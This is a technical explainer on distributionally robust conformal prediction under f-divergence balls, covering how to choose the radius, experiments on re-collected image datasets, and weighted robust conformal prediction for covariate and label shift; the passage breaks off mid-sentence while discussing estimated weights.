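# Distributionally robust conformal prediction over divergence neighborhoods

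## Split conformal prediction and what a shifted test distribution does to it

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single best guess with a set of possible answers, built to contain the true answer with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. For an image classifier, the set is a short list of classes, and for a model of house prices, it is an interval. The guarantee holds for any model, whether a large neural network or a badly fitting straight line, as long as the examples used to calibrate the method and the examples it meets later come from the same distribution.

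Distributionally robust conformal prediction relaxes that last condition. Its prediction sets are larger, but the guarantee holds for every test distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. These distributions form the ambiguity set, or ball, and the stated distance is its radius. Both ideas come from distributionally robust optimization, where one chooses a decision or model by its worst expected loss over such a ball. The robust methods differ largely in which distance they use and how large they make the radius.

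### From scores to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, uses a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled examples that were not used in training. It also needs a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is large when label y fits input x badly according to the model. For a regression model μ, the usual score is the absolute error |y − μ(x)|. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability that the model gives to class y. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) rank the choice of score as the most important implementation decision.

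The target coverage, 1 − α, is the probability with which the prediction set should contain the true label. The user computes the score of each calibration example with its true label, sorts the n scores, and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, that is, (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. The prediction set for a new input x contains every label y with s(x, y) at or below the threshold. With n = 1000 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If the scores are a house-price model's absolute errors and the threshold is $40,000, every later prediction interval extends $40,000 on either side of the predicted price.

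Coverage follows from an argument about ranks. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the test example with its true label, which the user cannot see. The set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the threshold. Suppose the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. This is a weaker condition than being independent draws from one distribution. With n = 1000 and α = 0.1, the test score is then equally likely to have any of the 1001 ranks, if ties are broken at random. It falls at or below the 901st smallest calibration score when its rank among all 1001 scores is 901 or lower, which has probability 901/1001, or about 0.9001. For general n and α, and without ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

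The "+1" in the formula counts the test example, which is ranked along with the calibration examples. With fewer than nine calibration examples at α = 0.1, or fewer than nineteen at α = 0.05, k is larger than n and no k-th score exists. The threshold is then infinite, and the prediction set contains every possible label. Robust methods use a higher-ranked score than the 901st, so they need more calibration examples to avoid an infinite threshold.

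The argument makes no assumption about the quality of the model, but a poor model produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores were pure noise, the sets would be random selections of labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

### Two kinds of coverage

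The 90% in this guarantee is marginal coverage, an average over both calibration sets and test examples. In practice, a user has only one calibration set, and if it happens to contain too many small scores, the threshold stays too low for every later test example. Angelopoulos and Bates, crediting Vladimir Vovk, show that the coverage from a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For n = 1000 and α = 0.1, this is Beta(901, 100), with a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. Coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and a little under half of all calibration sets give less than 90%.

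Calibration-conditional coverage is a stricter guarantee. It requires that, with high probability over the draw of the calibration set, coverage given that set is at least 1 − α. This is achieved by using a higher-ranked score as the threshold, such as the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st for 90% coverage with 95% confidence at n = 1000. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses this two-level guarantee by default and notes that, with few calibration examples and heavy-tailed scores, the higher rank can far overshoot the true quantile or give an infinite threshold. A risk-controlling prediction set extends this kind of guarantee from missed labels to other losses. With high probability over the calibration draw, its expected loss on a new example stays below a level chosen in advance.

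Neither kind of coverage guarantees anything for particular inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with prediction sets that always contain the true label for A and never for B. These sets satisfy a 90% marginal coverage guarantee.

### What happens when the inputs shift

If group B grows to 20% of the people the model is used on after deployment, coverage drops to 80%, even though the model, the threshold, and the relation between inputs and labels within each group have not changed. The rank argument fails because the test score is no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores. It now comes from a distribution with more weight on large values, so it ranks high more often than a calibration score does, and the probability that its rank is 901 or lower falls below 901/1001.

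How much this matters on real data depends on whether the model's errors grow in the direction the inputs move. In *Robust Validation*, which introduced f-divergence balls to conformal prediction, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2023) ran a test on nine regression benchmark datasets from the public UCI repository. They split each dataset at random into three equal parts, fitted a random forest on the first, calibrated 95% intervals with the absolute-error score on the second, and measured coverage on the third. They repeated this 50 times per dataset.

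The shift came from reweighting the third part. Let v be the first principal component of the test inputs, the direction in which they vary most, and let x̄ be their mean. Each test example received a weight proportional to exp(a·vᵀ(x − x̄)), so a positive a gives more weight to examples far along v and a negative a gives more to those at the other end. The tilting parameter a took the values 0, ±0.02, ±0.04, ±0.08, ±0.16, ±0.32 and ±0.64. The labels and the distribution of Y given X did not change, so this is a pure covariate shift.

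Even at small values of a, the standard intervals' coverage often fell below 95%, sometimes far below. Cauchois and colleagues single out five datasets (abalone, delta ailerons, kinematics, puma and airfoil) on which average coverage did not stay above the nominal level until they reran the experiment with the robust method. The shifts are artificial, and the experiment is only a motivating example in the paper, but they did not search for a direction that would hurt the model. The tilt follows the direction in which the data already vary most, which is about the first place one would expect future data to drift.

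When only the input distribution shifts, coverage can be restored by weighting the calibration scores with the likelihood ratio between test and calibration inputs, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) show in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. This ratio must be known or estimated accurately, and an accurate estimate is hard to get in high dimensions. Cauchois and colleagues also object, crediting Michael Jordan, that a shift confined to the inputs is no more plausible in practice than a more general one, especially when there are unobserved confounders. Their own approach bounds the size of the shift without assuming a particular form.

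### Coverage over a ball reduces to one quantile

Let Q₀ be the distribution of the calibration pairs (X, Y), and let C(X) be the prediction set. The robust goal is

Q(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution Q in a ball around Q₀.

The problem looks hopeless in this form, because X may be an image with a million pixels and the ball contains every distortion of the joint distribution of images and labels up to a certain size.

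Guaranteeing coverage of at least 1 − α under every Q in the neighborhood is manageable because the prediction sets have a simple form. C(x) contains y whenever s(x, y) ≤ t, for some threshold t. The coverage under Q is therefore the probability that the score is at most t, which depends on Q only through the score's distribution P on the real line. A threshold works if it is at least as large as the (1 − α)-quantile of every such P, so the smallest one that works is the largest of these quantiles, the worst-case quantile. For f-divergence balls, Cauchois and colleagues show that it equals an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores at a level somewhat above 1 − α.

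With this reduction, the user keeps the existing model and changes only one number. Distributionally robust optimization, by contrast, ordinarily trains a new model against the worst case, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

### Measuring the shift with f-divergences

To say how far a test distribution P lies from a calibration distribution P₀, one can look at the likelihood ratio dP/dP₀, which is 2 wherever P makes an outcome twice as probable as P₀ does, and 1 everywhere if the two agree. An f-divergence is the average of a convex function f of this ratio under the calibration distribution:

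D_f(P‖P₀) = ∫ f(dP/dP₀) dP₀, with f(1) = 0.

It is zero when the distributions coincide and never negative. Different choices of f penalise large ratios more or less severely.

In an example with only two outcomes, the prediction set either contains the true label (a hit) or does not (a miss). A miss has probability 0.1 under the calibration distribution and 0.2 under the test distribution, so the likelihood ratio of test to calibration is 2 for a miss and 8/9 for a hit.

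The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses f(t) = t log t, which gives 0.2·log 2 + 0.8·log(8/9), or about 0.044 with natural logarithms. The chi-square divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)², which gives 0.1·(2 − 1)² + 0.9·(8/9 − 1)² = 0.111. Total variation uses f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which gives ½·(0.1·1 + 0.9·1/9) = 0.1. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, so it lies between 0 and 1. The other two divergences have no upper limit, and they are infinite if the test distribution puts any probability where the calibration distribution has none.

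Papers put different constants in front of f, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing which constant was used. Cauchois and colleagues define chi-square with ½(t − 1)² but use (t − 1)² in a synthetic experiment. For total variation they use |t − 1|, which gives twice the value of the ½|t − 1| in *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on robot planning. From here on, chi-square uses f(t) = (t − 1)² and total variation uses f(t) = ½|t − 1|, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

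By the data-processing inequality, if the same function is applied to draws from two distributions, the f-divergence between the resulting distributions is no larger than that between the original ones. The score is a function of (X, Y), so if the test distribution of (X, Y) lies within ρ of the calibration distribution, the test distribution of the score also lies within ρ of its calibration distribution. A threshold that is safe for all score distributions in the ball is therefore safe for all those shifts of the data. The inequality holds for the score because the likelihood ratio at a given score value is an average of the likelihood ratios of all pairs (x, y) that share this score, and for a convex f, the value of f at an average is at most the average of the values of f.

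Repeating the step reduces the score to a hit or a miss. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) does this in its coverage proof, where it reduces a shift of the labels given the input to a comparison of two Bernoulli distributions. The two-outcome example therefore gives a general bound. If a set has 90% coverage under the calibration distribution, no test distribution within a chi-square distance of 0.111 can push its coverage below 80%, because a larger drop would require a larger divergence between the hit-or-miss distributions alone. The same floor holds for a Kullback–Leibler distance of 0.044 and for a total variation of 0.1.

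This gives a better scale for the UCI tilts than the parameter a, whose effect depends on the spread of the inputs along v. If the inputs are Gaussian along v with standard deviation σ, a tilt of a has a chi-square divergence of exp(a²σ²) − 1. At a = 0.02, that is 0.0004 for σ = 1 and 0.041 for σ = 10. Cauchois and colleagues put the median over all datasets and tilts at roughly 0.01, and for the five datasets named above they report 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and, for airfoil, 3.65. They do not specify which of their two constants applies, so these figures may need doubling. A divergence of 0.01 can lower the coverage of a 95% set to 92.8% at worst, and one of 0.05 can lower it to 90.1%, so gross failures of coverage require a shift well beyond the median.

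When shifts are unrestricted, working with scores instead of data is no more conservative at the same radius, because any score distribution in the ball also arises from a shift of (X, Y) of the same size. Reweighting each pair by the likelihood ratio at its score gives such a shift. However, a large change in the inputs may barely change the model's errors. Photographs taken with a new camera can differ from the old ones in every pixel and still produce nearly the same scores. The radius then has to cover only the shift in the scores, which may be much smaller than the shift in the data.

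## Choosing the radius, and the test on re-collected image datasets

A robust prediction set guarantees a target coverage, such as 90%, for every shift up to a size ρ that the user chooses. Coverage may fall below the target if the true shift is larger than ρ, and the sets are larger than necessary if it is much smaller. Cauchois and colleagues say that how to choose the right level of robustness is perhaps the most glaring question their paper leaves open, and they describe their own method as well motivated but heuristic.

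For the chi-square divergence, one formula connects the radius to the threshold. Suppose the threshold sits at level β of the calibration scores, so that the set contains the true label with probability β when nothing has shifted. Lowering the coverage to c takes a chi-square divergence of at least

(β − c)² / (β(1 − β)),

and a shift of exactly this size can do it. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 the formula gives 0.111, as in the two-outcome example above. It also gives the inflated level, the level above 1 − α at which the threshold keeps the target coverage under every shift in the ball. To keep coverage at 0.90 under every shift up to 0.111, the threshold has to sit at the level from which a fall to 0.90 uses up the whole 0.111, which is about 0.963. With 1000 calibration examples, the user takes the 964th smallest score instead of the 901st.

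Thresholds and radii are in fact interchangeable, as Cauchois and colleagues prove for calibration scores that are all distinct. Every threshold above the ordinary one has a largest radius that it survives, and the robust set built with that radius is the same set. For a 90% target, some of these radii are:

| Level of the threshold | Chi-square | Kullback–Leibler | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
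| 0.95 | 0.053 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| 0.963 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.144 | 0.090 |

A user who has no intuition for what a chi-square divergence of 0.1 means can therefore choose the threshold another way and then compute ρ. Both procedures that Cauchois and colleagues propose do this.

### Learning a radius from the calibration data

Coverage is usually lower on some parts of the data, such as old houses, so overall coverage falls if future data contain more of them. A threshold high enough to reach the target coverage on every sizeable part of the calibration data also reaches it on any future mixture of those parts. Cauchois and colleagues see no reason to expect future data to shift less than the existing data already vary.

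To make "part" precise, they use slabs. A direction v is a weighted combination of the input features, for instance one that rises with a house's age and falls with its floor area, and a slab contains all inputs x for which vᵀx lies between two values. The sampling procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, has four steps:

1. Draw k directions at random, for instance uniformly from the unit sphere.
2. For a candidate threshold q, find in each direction the slab with the lowest coverage among those that hold at least a fraction δ of the calibration examples.
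3. Take the smallest q at which this lowest coverage is at least 1 − α in all but a small fraction α_v of the directions.
4. Convert q into a radius ρ̂.

For a single direction v, once the examples are sorted by vᵀx, a linear-time algorithm can find the stretch with the highest density of misses. Searching over all directions at once is a non-convex problem that becomes intractable in high dimensions, so the procedure samples directions and tolerates a few bad ones.

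Step 4 adds another guarantee to the prediction sets without changing them. The slabs represent changes in the inputs only, but the radius also covers a change in the labels given the inputs, as long as the resulting shift in the scores is no larger than ρ̂.

The user chooses δ instead of ρ, and δ limits how large ρ̂ can get. A threshold that misses a fraction αδ of all calibration examples misses at most a fraction α of any group that holds a fraction δ of them, even if every miss falls in that group. The procedure therefore never needs a level above 1 − αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 1/3, that level is 0.983, which corresponds to a chi-square radius of 0.068. The learned radius cannot be much higher than this on any dataset, however uneven. Lowering δ to 1/6 raises the limit to 0.21.

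These radii are small compared with the shifts that the slabs represent. If all test inputs came from a single slab containing a third of the calibration data, the chi-square divergence would be 1/δ − 1 = 2, about thirty times the ceiling. The prediction sets keep their coverage under that shift because the threshold is calculated from such slabs, but not under every shift of that size.

Cauchois and colleagues prove that the coverage found on the calibration sample carries over to the population. With high probability, in a fraction of nearly 1 − α_v of all directions, including those never sampled, every slab containing slightly more than a fraction δ of the population has coverage of at least 1 − α minus an error term. In d dimensions, this error shrinks like √(d log n / (δn)). The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the data distribution and requires only that the family of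 regions have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how rich a family of sets is, which for slabs is of order d. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the worst coverage is also at most 1 − α plus an error that vanishes as n grows, in at least a fraction of roughly α_v of the directions.

The theorem does not specify the constant in front of the error term. If the constant were 1, then n = 5000, d = 10 and δ = 1/3 would give an error of about 0.23, which is far too large for a useful guarantee about a 95% set. The theorem shows that the procedure works with enough data, but it does not show that 5000 examples are enough.

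Sampling thousands of directions takes time, and shifts along most of them do little harm to coverage. The regression procedure, Algorithm 2, instead looks for a single harmful direction. It splits the calibration set in two and regresses the scores on the inputs in one part to find a direction v̂ along which the scores tend to increase. On the other part, it raises the threshold until coverage is at least 1 − α in every region v̂ᵀx ≥ a that contains at least a fraction δ of the examples. It then computes ρ̂ from the threshold as before. A variant replaces the regression with a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate the larger half of the scores from the smaller half. The running time grows like nd·min(n, d), compared with knd for the sampling procedure.

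The regression works well when noise increases in one direction. In the example from Cauchois and colleagues, Y equals a regression function of X plus Gaussian noise whose size grows with vᵀX for some fixed v. Standard intervals have the same width everywhere, so they cover too little where vᵀX is large. Regressing the absolute errors on X should recover v.

Cauchois and colleagues prove that this procedure is consistent, meaning that the worst coverage over all directions approaches 1 − α as the calibration set grows. The proof requires that the regression finds the right direction in the limit. It also makes the strong assumption that a single direction v* is the worst for every threshold and every region size. Formally, for any score level and any percentile, the probability that an example scores above that level and lies above that percentile along v* must be at least as large as for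 any other direction. This fails if, for instance, moderately large errors occur mostly in old houses and the very largest errors mostly in remote districts, because the worst direction then depends on the threshold. Cauchois and colleagues acknowledge that such an assumption fits poorly with the distribution-free aims of conformal prediction. If the assumption fails, the sets are still robust over the ball of radius ρ̂, but they may not protect against a shift in the worst direction.

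### Tests on synthetic and tilted data

In a synthetic experiment, Cauchois and colleagues generated labels from a linear model with ten standard normal inputs and shifted the test inputs by two standard deviations along the first axis. They used the squared error of a linear predictor as the score, and rotated the predictor in steps from the correct one to a completely wrong one. The calibration and test sets each had 5000 examples. They set the radius with the sampling procedure, using 5000 directions, δ = 1/3 and α_v = 0.05.

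With the correct predictor, the standard and robust sets both reached 95% coverage, and the robust sets were only slightly larger. As the predictor got worse, the coverage of the standard sets dropped sharply, while the robust sets held their coverage over a fairly wide range of misspecification. The chi-square divergence between the two input distributions is e⁴ − 1, or about 54, which is far larger than any radius this procedure could produce. The robust sets can still maintain coverage because the correct predictor's errors do not depend on the inputs, so its scores do not shift, and a mildly wrong predictor's scores shift only a little.

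Cauchois and colleagues then reran the experiment on the nine UCI datasets and the exponential tilts with the chi-square radius fixed at 0.01, their rough figure for the median tilt. The rerun therefore tests the robust sets but not the procedures for choosing ρ. At a 95% target, this radius raises the level to 0.968, or to 0.973 if their definition of the divergence includes the factor ½.

Average coverage now stayed above 95% on the five datasets listed earlier. Their measured divergences were all larger than the radius, so the guarantee did not cover them. A threshold at level 0.968 guarantees only 92.8% coverage for a divergence of 0.05, and 63% for airfoil's 3.65. The tilts were much milder than the worst shifts of the same divergence, because a worst-case shift moves probability onto the examples that the prediction set misses, while a tilt along the main direction of the inputs moves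 it onto both covered and missed examples.

The robust sets did not restore coverage on banking or on Boston and California housing. Cauchois and colleagues attribute this to divergences roughly twice as large as on the other datasets, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since airfoil had a divergence of 3.65 and kept its coverage. The radius was also lower than they intended. They meant to use the median over nine datasets, which must be at least 0.02 because none of the medians they report for individual datasets is smaller, but the radius they used was below 0.02.

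### The re-collected image datasets

The image experiments use shifts that nobody designed, unlike the artificial tilts. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Classifiers still lost between 3% and 15% of their accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and more than 11% on the new ImageNet images. No one knows exactly what changed, so these sets are a good stand-in for the drift that occurs after a model is deployed.

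In 2020, Cauchois and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 70% of each original dataset, calibrated on the remaining 30%, and used the negative log-probability of a label as its score. The test sets were CIFAR-10.1, with 2000 images, ImageNetV2, with 10,000, and QMNIST, with 50,000 handwritten digits that extend the MNIST collection. The target coverage was 95% for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 90% for ImageNet. They averaged results over 20 random splits and chose the chi-square radius by sampling, by regression and with the support vector machine.

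The standard sets covered 88% on CIFAR-10.1, against a target of 95%, and 80% on ImageNetV2, against a target of 90%. They also fell short on QMNIST, where classifiers lose much less accuracy. The robust sets had higher coverage on all three datasets, whichever way the radius was chosen. With the sampling procedure, they reached the target without overshooting. Cauchois and colleagues plot the set sizes but do not tabulate them. They describe the robust sets as not substantially larger than the standard ones, which they find somewhat surprising given how many classes ImageNet has.

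This is the best evidence in the paper that one can choose a useful radius from calibration data alone. All three ways of choosing it improved coverage, even though the re-collected images are unlikely to satisfy their assumptions about the shift. However, the experiment compares them only with the standard method. Any moderate increase in the threshold would have raised coverage, and the experiment does not show whether the learned radii did better than, say, aiming for 95% coverage on ImageNet from the start.

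The standard sets' loss of coverage also gives a lower bound on the size of these shifts. By the formula, a fall from 0.95 to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 requires a chi-square divergence of at least 0.103, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 on ImageNet requires at least 0.111. To guarantee the target coverage under every shift of that size, the threshold would have to be set at level 0.987 for CIFAR-10 and 0.963 for ImageNet. With δ = 1/3, as in the synthetic experiment, the learned radius for CIFAR-10 could not exceed 0.068, so CIFAR-10.1 would lie outside the ball. The radius could reach 0.103 only if δ were about 0.27 or less. As with the UCI tilts, good coverage on a shift outside the ball is an empirical success, because the theorem does not guarantee it.

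### Why a sample cannot bound the shift from above

The values 0.103 and 0.111 are only lower bounds on the divergence. They are computed from the split into hits and misses at one threshold, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the full score distributions is at least as large, and it can be much larger. Suppose that the 20% of ImageNetV2 images that the standard set missed all had scores above the 0.963 level. The robust set would then miss the same 20%, and allowing for a shift of 0.111 would not improve coverage. The divergence in that case would be at least 0.74, but the standard set's coverage alone isn't enough to distinguish it from the harmless case.

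Using the whole sample of test scores, rather than a single threshold, gives a better lower bound on the divergence but still no upper bound. Suppose the test distribution matches the calibration distribution except that it puts 1/20,000 of its probability on scores the calibration distribution never produces. The chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergences are then infinite, but a test sample of 2000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such score, in which case nobody could detect the change from the sample.

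Total variation does not blow up in this way, but a sample cannot give a useful upper bound on it either. For example, we can divide the range of the scores into a trillion intervals of equal probability, pair neighbouring intervals, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which interval gets the probability of both. The new distribution has a total variation distance of 0.5 and a chi-square divergence of 1 from the old one. A sample of 10,000 scores from the new distribution will almost certainly contain no two from the same pair of intervals, so it looks just like a sample from the old one. Estimators of divergence exclude such cases by assuming smooth densities.

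The coin-toss example also shows that the divergence is the wrong thing to estimate. Probability moves only between neighbouring intervals, so coverage hardly changes, but a chi-square radius of 1 would raise the level for a 90% target to 0.992. Coverage depends on one quantile of the test scores, which is easy to estimate from labelled test examples. Nineteen examples are enough for ordinary split conformal prediction at 95%, which needs no radius. With the 2000 labelled images of CIFAR-10.1, coverage would vary between calibration samples with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. Anyone with enough labelled test data to estimate ρ would do better to calibrate on those data directly.

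Recent work has not solved this problem. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) considers a related one, where the distribution of outcomes for a single input is unknown. It concludes that there is no distribution-free guarantee that the true distribution lies in the ambiguity set without repeated observations for the same input or strong structural assumptions. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* treats the radius as a design choice in its experiments with corrupted images. For Lévy–Prokhorov balls, it selects values that give small prediction sets and just reach the required success rate on those images. This shows what the method can do with a well-chosen radius, but a user who could measure that success rate would already have the labels needed for direct calibration.

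### Radii from past shifts

A radius is useful when there are no labelled test examples yet. For example, a hospital about to adopt a diagnostic model may have no outcomes of its own, while nine hospitals that adopted it earlier have outcomes from their own patients. For each of the nine, one can find the level at which the original threshold should have been set to give 90% coverage there, and convert that level into a radius. This does not require estimating a divergence, so the problem in the coin-toss example does not arise.

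If the tenth hospital is exchangeable with the other nine, the rank argument applies to hospitals as it did to examples, so the largest of the nine radii is large enough for the tenth with probability at least 9/10. The chance that the set covers a new patient there is then at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A higher overall guarantee requires either more hospitals or a stricter target within each. Exchangeability is the weak point, since the hospitals that adopt a model first may differ from those that adopt it later.

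*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) develops a version of this idea for distributionally robust optimization. One model predicts the distribution of future outcomes, and a second predicts how far off that prediction will be, which gives the radius. Split conformal prediction then corrects the radius, using past tasks as calibration examples. In experiments on inventory and portfolio problems, the calibration was reliable in controlled settings, but the learned radii were not consistently smaller than conventional ones and did not consistently lead to better decisions. Guo also warns that randomly splitting financial data, which arrive in sequence, would leak information and invalidate the guarantee.

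*Conformal-DRO* (2026) builds its ambiguity set without a radius. It treats the future distribution as a random draw and combines conformal sets at many levels. A distribution belongs to the ambiguity set if the probability it places outside these conformal sets, averaged over the levels, stays below a bound. Since the bound comes from the coverage of the conformal sets, it protects against a shift only if that coverage still holds under the shift.

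Cauchois and colleagues used a COVID-19 time series to test a radius set from recent data. They predicted the share of positive tests in 3140 US counties over 34 weeks in 2021, from three features: recent case rates, doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms and survey reports of such symptoms. They fitted a logistic model on one week, calibrated it on the next and tested it on the week after that, then repeated the process. To protect against the change from the calibration week to the test week, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training week and the calibration week as the radius. They obtained this divergence once with the regression procedure and once with a nonparametric estimator.

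The standard intervals fell short of the 90% coverage target, but both robust versions met it. The robust intervals still generally contained the true values in Michigan on 16 April 2021, during a sudden surge. Unlike the image tests, the experiment also included a simple baseline, standard intervals at a 95% level, which guard against a total variation shift of 0.05. These also had about the right coverage and were only slightly longer than most of the others. The authors judged that the nonparametric estimator best balanced coverage and length. But it had only three features to handle here, and its smoothness assumptions are much harder to defend for images.

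In some applications the radius has a physical meaning, as with image noise of known strength. In distributionally robust optimization, it often comes from a concentration inequality, which bounds sampling error but not distribution shift.

### Radii as sensitivity values, and unlabelled inputs

A user without past shifts can instead report the largest radius at which a given threshold still provides the required coverage. For a threshold at the 0.95 level and a requirement of 90%, that radius is a chi-square divergence of 0.053. Computing it requires no information about the test distribution. Readers can compare it with shifts they know of. For example, it is about half the minimum divergence implied by ImageNetV2, so a shift like that could reduce coverage below 90%.

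Cauchois and colleagues develop this idea for one input feature at a time. They estimate the highest miss rate that a shift in that feature alone can cause, as a function of the shift's size. The size is the largest factor by which any value of the feature can become more common. For example, a factor of 2 allows all future houses to come from the older half of the calibration data. The miss-rate curve depends only on the calibration distribution, so labelled calibration data are enough to estimate it. Under regularity conditions, the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n.

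They drew these curves for 90% intervals from linear regression on three UCI datasets, with 25 random splits each. Coverage was most sensitive to the age of the house in the real-estate data and to air pressure in the weather data, while all features mattered about equally for wine quality. They then measured the actual miss rates among test examples with the highest or lowest values of each feature, which stayed below the estimated maximum on all three datasets. A user can see from such a curve which feature to monitor after deployment, but not the effect of a change in how the labels depend on the inputs.

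Unlabelled test inputs can further reduce the guesswork, and they are often available long before labels. For example, a hospital knows its patients' ages and test results before it knows how they fare. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that such inputs can be used to estimate the likelihood ratio that their weighting method needs to correct for the change in the inputs. But unlabelled inputs contain no information about whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed, so the user still has to choose a radius for that part of the shift.

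## Reweighting for the inputs and a ball for the labels

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Jiahao Ai and Zhimei Ren, 2024, revised May 2025) treats the shift in the inputs separately from the shift in the labels given the inputs. Its method, weighted robust conformal prediction (WRCP), reweights the calibration scores to correct for the shift in the inputs and puts an f-divergence ball only around the distribution of labels given inputs. The ball's radius then has to cover only the part of the shift that can't be detected without labels.

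P is the distribution of the calibration pairs (X, Y), and Q is the distribution of the test pairs. P_X and Q_X are the distributions of the inputs under P and Q, and P_{Y|X} and Q_{Y|X} are the distributions of the labels given the inputs.

### Weighting the calibration scores

The weight of an input is the likelihood ratio of test to calibration inputs, w(x) = dQ_X/dP_X(x). Angelopoulos and colleagues give demographic change as a typical case. In the earlier example, group B grows from 10% to 20% of the population, so its members get weight 2 and members of group A get weight 8/9.

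Suppose the calibration set has 900 examples from A and 100 from B, and every score in B is larger than every score in A. The ordinary threshold for 90% coverage is the 901st smallest score, which is the smallest score in B. It covers all of A but almost none of B, so it covers about 80% of the new population. After weighting, the scores from A add up to 800 and those from B to 200. The threshold is now the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, which is the 51st smallest score in B, or the 951st overall. It covers about half of B, so overall coverage returns to 90%.

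The test example counts too, as it did in the "+1" of the unweighted formula. For a test input x, calibration example i receives the share

p_i(x) = w(X_i) / (w(X₁) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)),

and the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite score. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the weighted threshold has marginal coverage of at least 1 − α if the weights are correct and test inputs never fall where the calibration distribution has no probability. A constant factor in w cancels, so the user needs the ratio only up to scale. The threshold varies with x, and if x is of a kind so rare in the calibration population that its own share exceeds α, the set contains every label.

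One test of the method used airfoil, the UCI dataset of wing-noise measurements, with two of its five inputs tilted. Over 5000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average, and intervals with the true weights covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more across splits with weighting than it did for ordinary intervals on unshifted data, because a few heavily weighted examples strongly affect the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as (Σw)²/Σw², which is 900 of the 1000 examples for groups A and B.

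This extra variation also affects the coverage a user gets from a single calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) reports that calibration-conditional coverage is in general worse with weights than without a shift, and gives an explicit higher level that restores a high-probability guarantee.

### Adding the ball

WRCP uses a higher quantile of the same weighted scores. The set C(x) contains y whenever s(x, y) is at most their β-quantile, where β is the inflated level for radius ρ. At ρ = 0, β equals 1 − α and WRCP is ordinary weighted conformal prediction. If w(x) = 1 everywhere, all weights are equal and WRCP becomes the method of Cauchois and colleagues, which uses a ball around the joint distribution.

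Theorem 1 guarantees marginal coverage of at least 1 − α when the weights are exact and D_f(Q_{Y|X=x}‖P_{Y|X=x}) ≤ ρ for almost every input x. The proof uses an intermediate population in which the inputs follow the test distribution and the labels given those inputs follow the calibration distribution. The weighted quantile has coverage of at least β on this population. Moving from the calibration to the test distribution of labels given inputs is a shift of size at most ρ, and the hit-or-miss argument shows that this shift cannot reduce coverage below 1 − α.

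The theorem requires that a set with coverage 1 before the shift still have coverage of at least 1 − α after the worst shift in the ball. This always holds for the Kullback–Leibler and chi-square divergences, which are infinite if the shift introduces labels that the calibration distribution never produces. For total variation, Ai and Ren give the condition as α ≥ ρ/2, which does not fit their definition, f(x) = ½|x − 1|. Under that definition, a shift of size ρ can move a fraction ρ of the probability onto new labels, so the worst-case coverage is 1 − ρ and the condition should be α ≥ ρ. The printed condition fits f(x) = |x − 1|, the convention of Cauchois and colleagues. The sets remain safe despite this error, because for ρ ≥ α the inflated level is 1 and the set contains every label.

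A Gaussian example shows how much separating the two shifts can shrink the ball. Suppose the mean of one input moves by one standard deviation, and the distribution of labels given the inputs shifts by 0.05 nats, the unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence with natural logarithms. The input shift alone contributes 0.5 nats, and the two divergences add, so a joint ball needs a radius of 0.55. At α = 0.1, even a radius of 0.5 raises the quantile level to 0.99974. With 1000 calibration examples, no score ranks that high, so the set contains every label. A finite threshold would require about 3800 examples at 0.5 nats and 6300 at 0.55.

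WRCP needs a level of 0.969, which with equal weights would be the 970th smallest of 1000 scores. The actual weights reduce the effective sample size to about 370, which is still plenty for that level. About one test input in 700 lies so far out that its own share of the total weight makes the threshold infinite.

The saving is this large only if the joint ball must cover the whole shift in the inputs. The ball needs to cover only the shift in the scores, so if the model's errors do not depend on the input whose distribution shifted, a joint radius of 0.05 is enough and reweighting gives no benefit.

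### Estimated weights

The user rarely knows w. To estimate it, Ai and Ren train a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. If the classifier gives input x a probability p(x) of coming from the test set, the odds p(x)/(1 − p(x)) are proportional to w(x). They split the test inputs in half and use each half to estimate the weights for the other.

Errors in the weights lower the guarantee, and the ball for the labels magnifies the loss. Let δ be the total variation distance between the true distribution of the test inputs and the one implied by the estimated weights,

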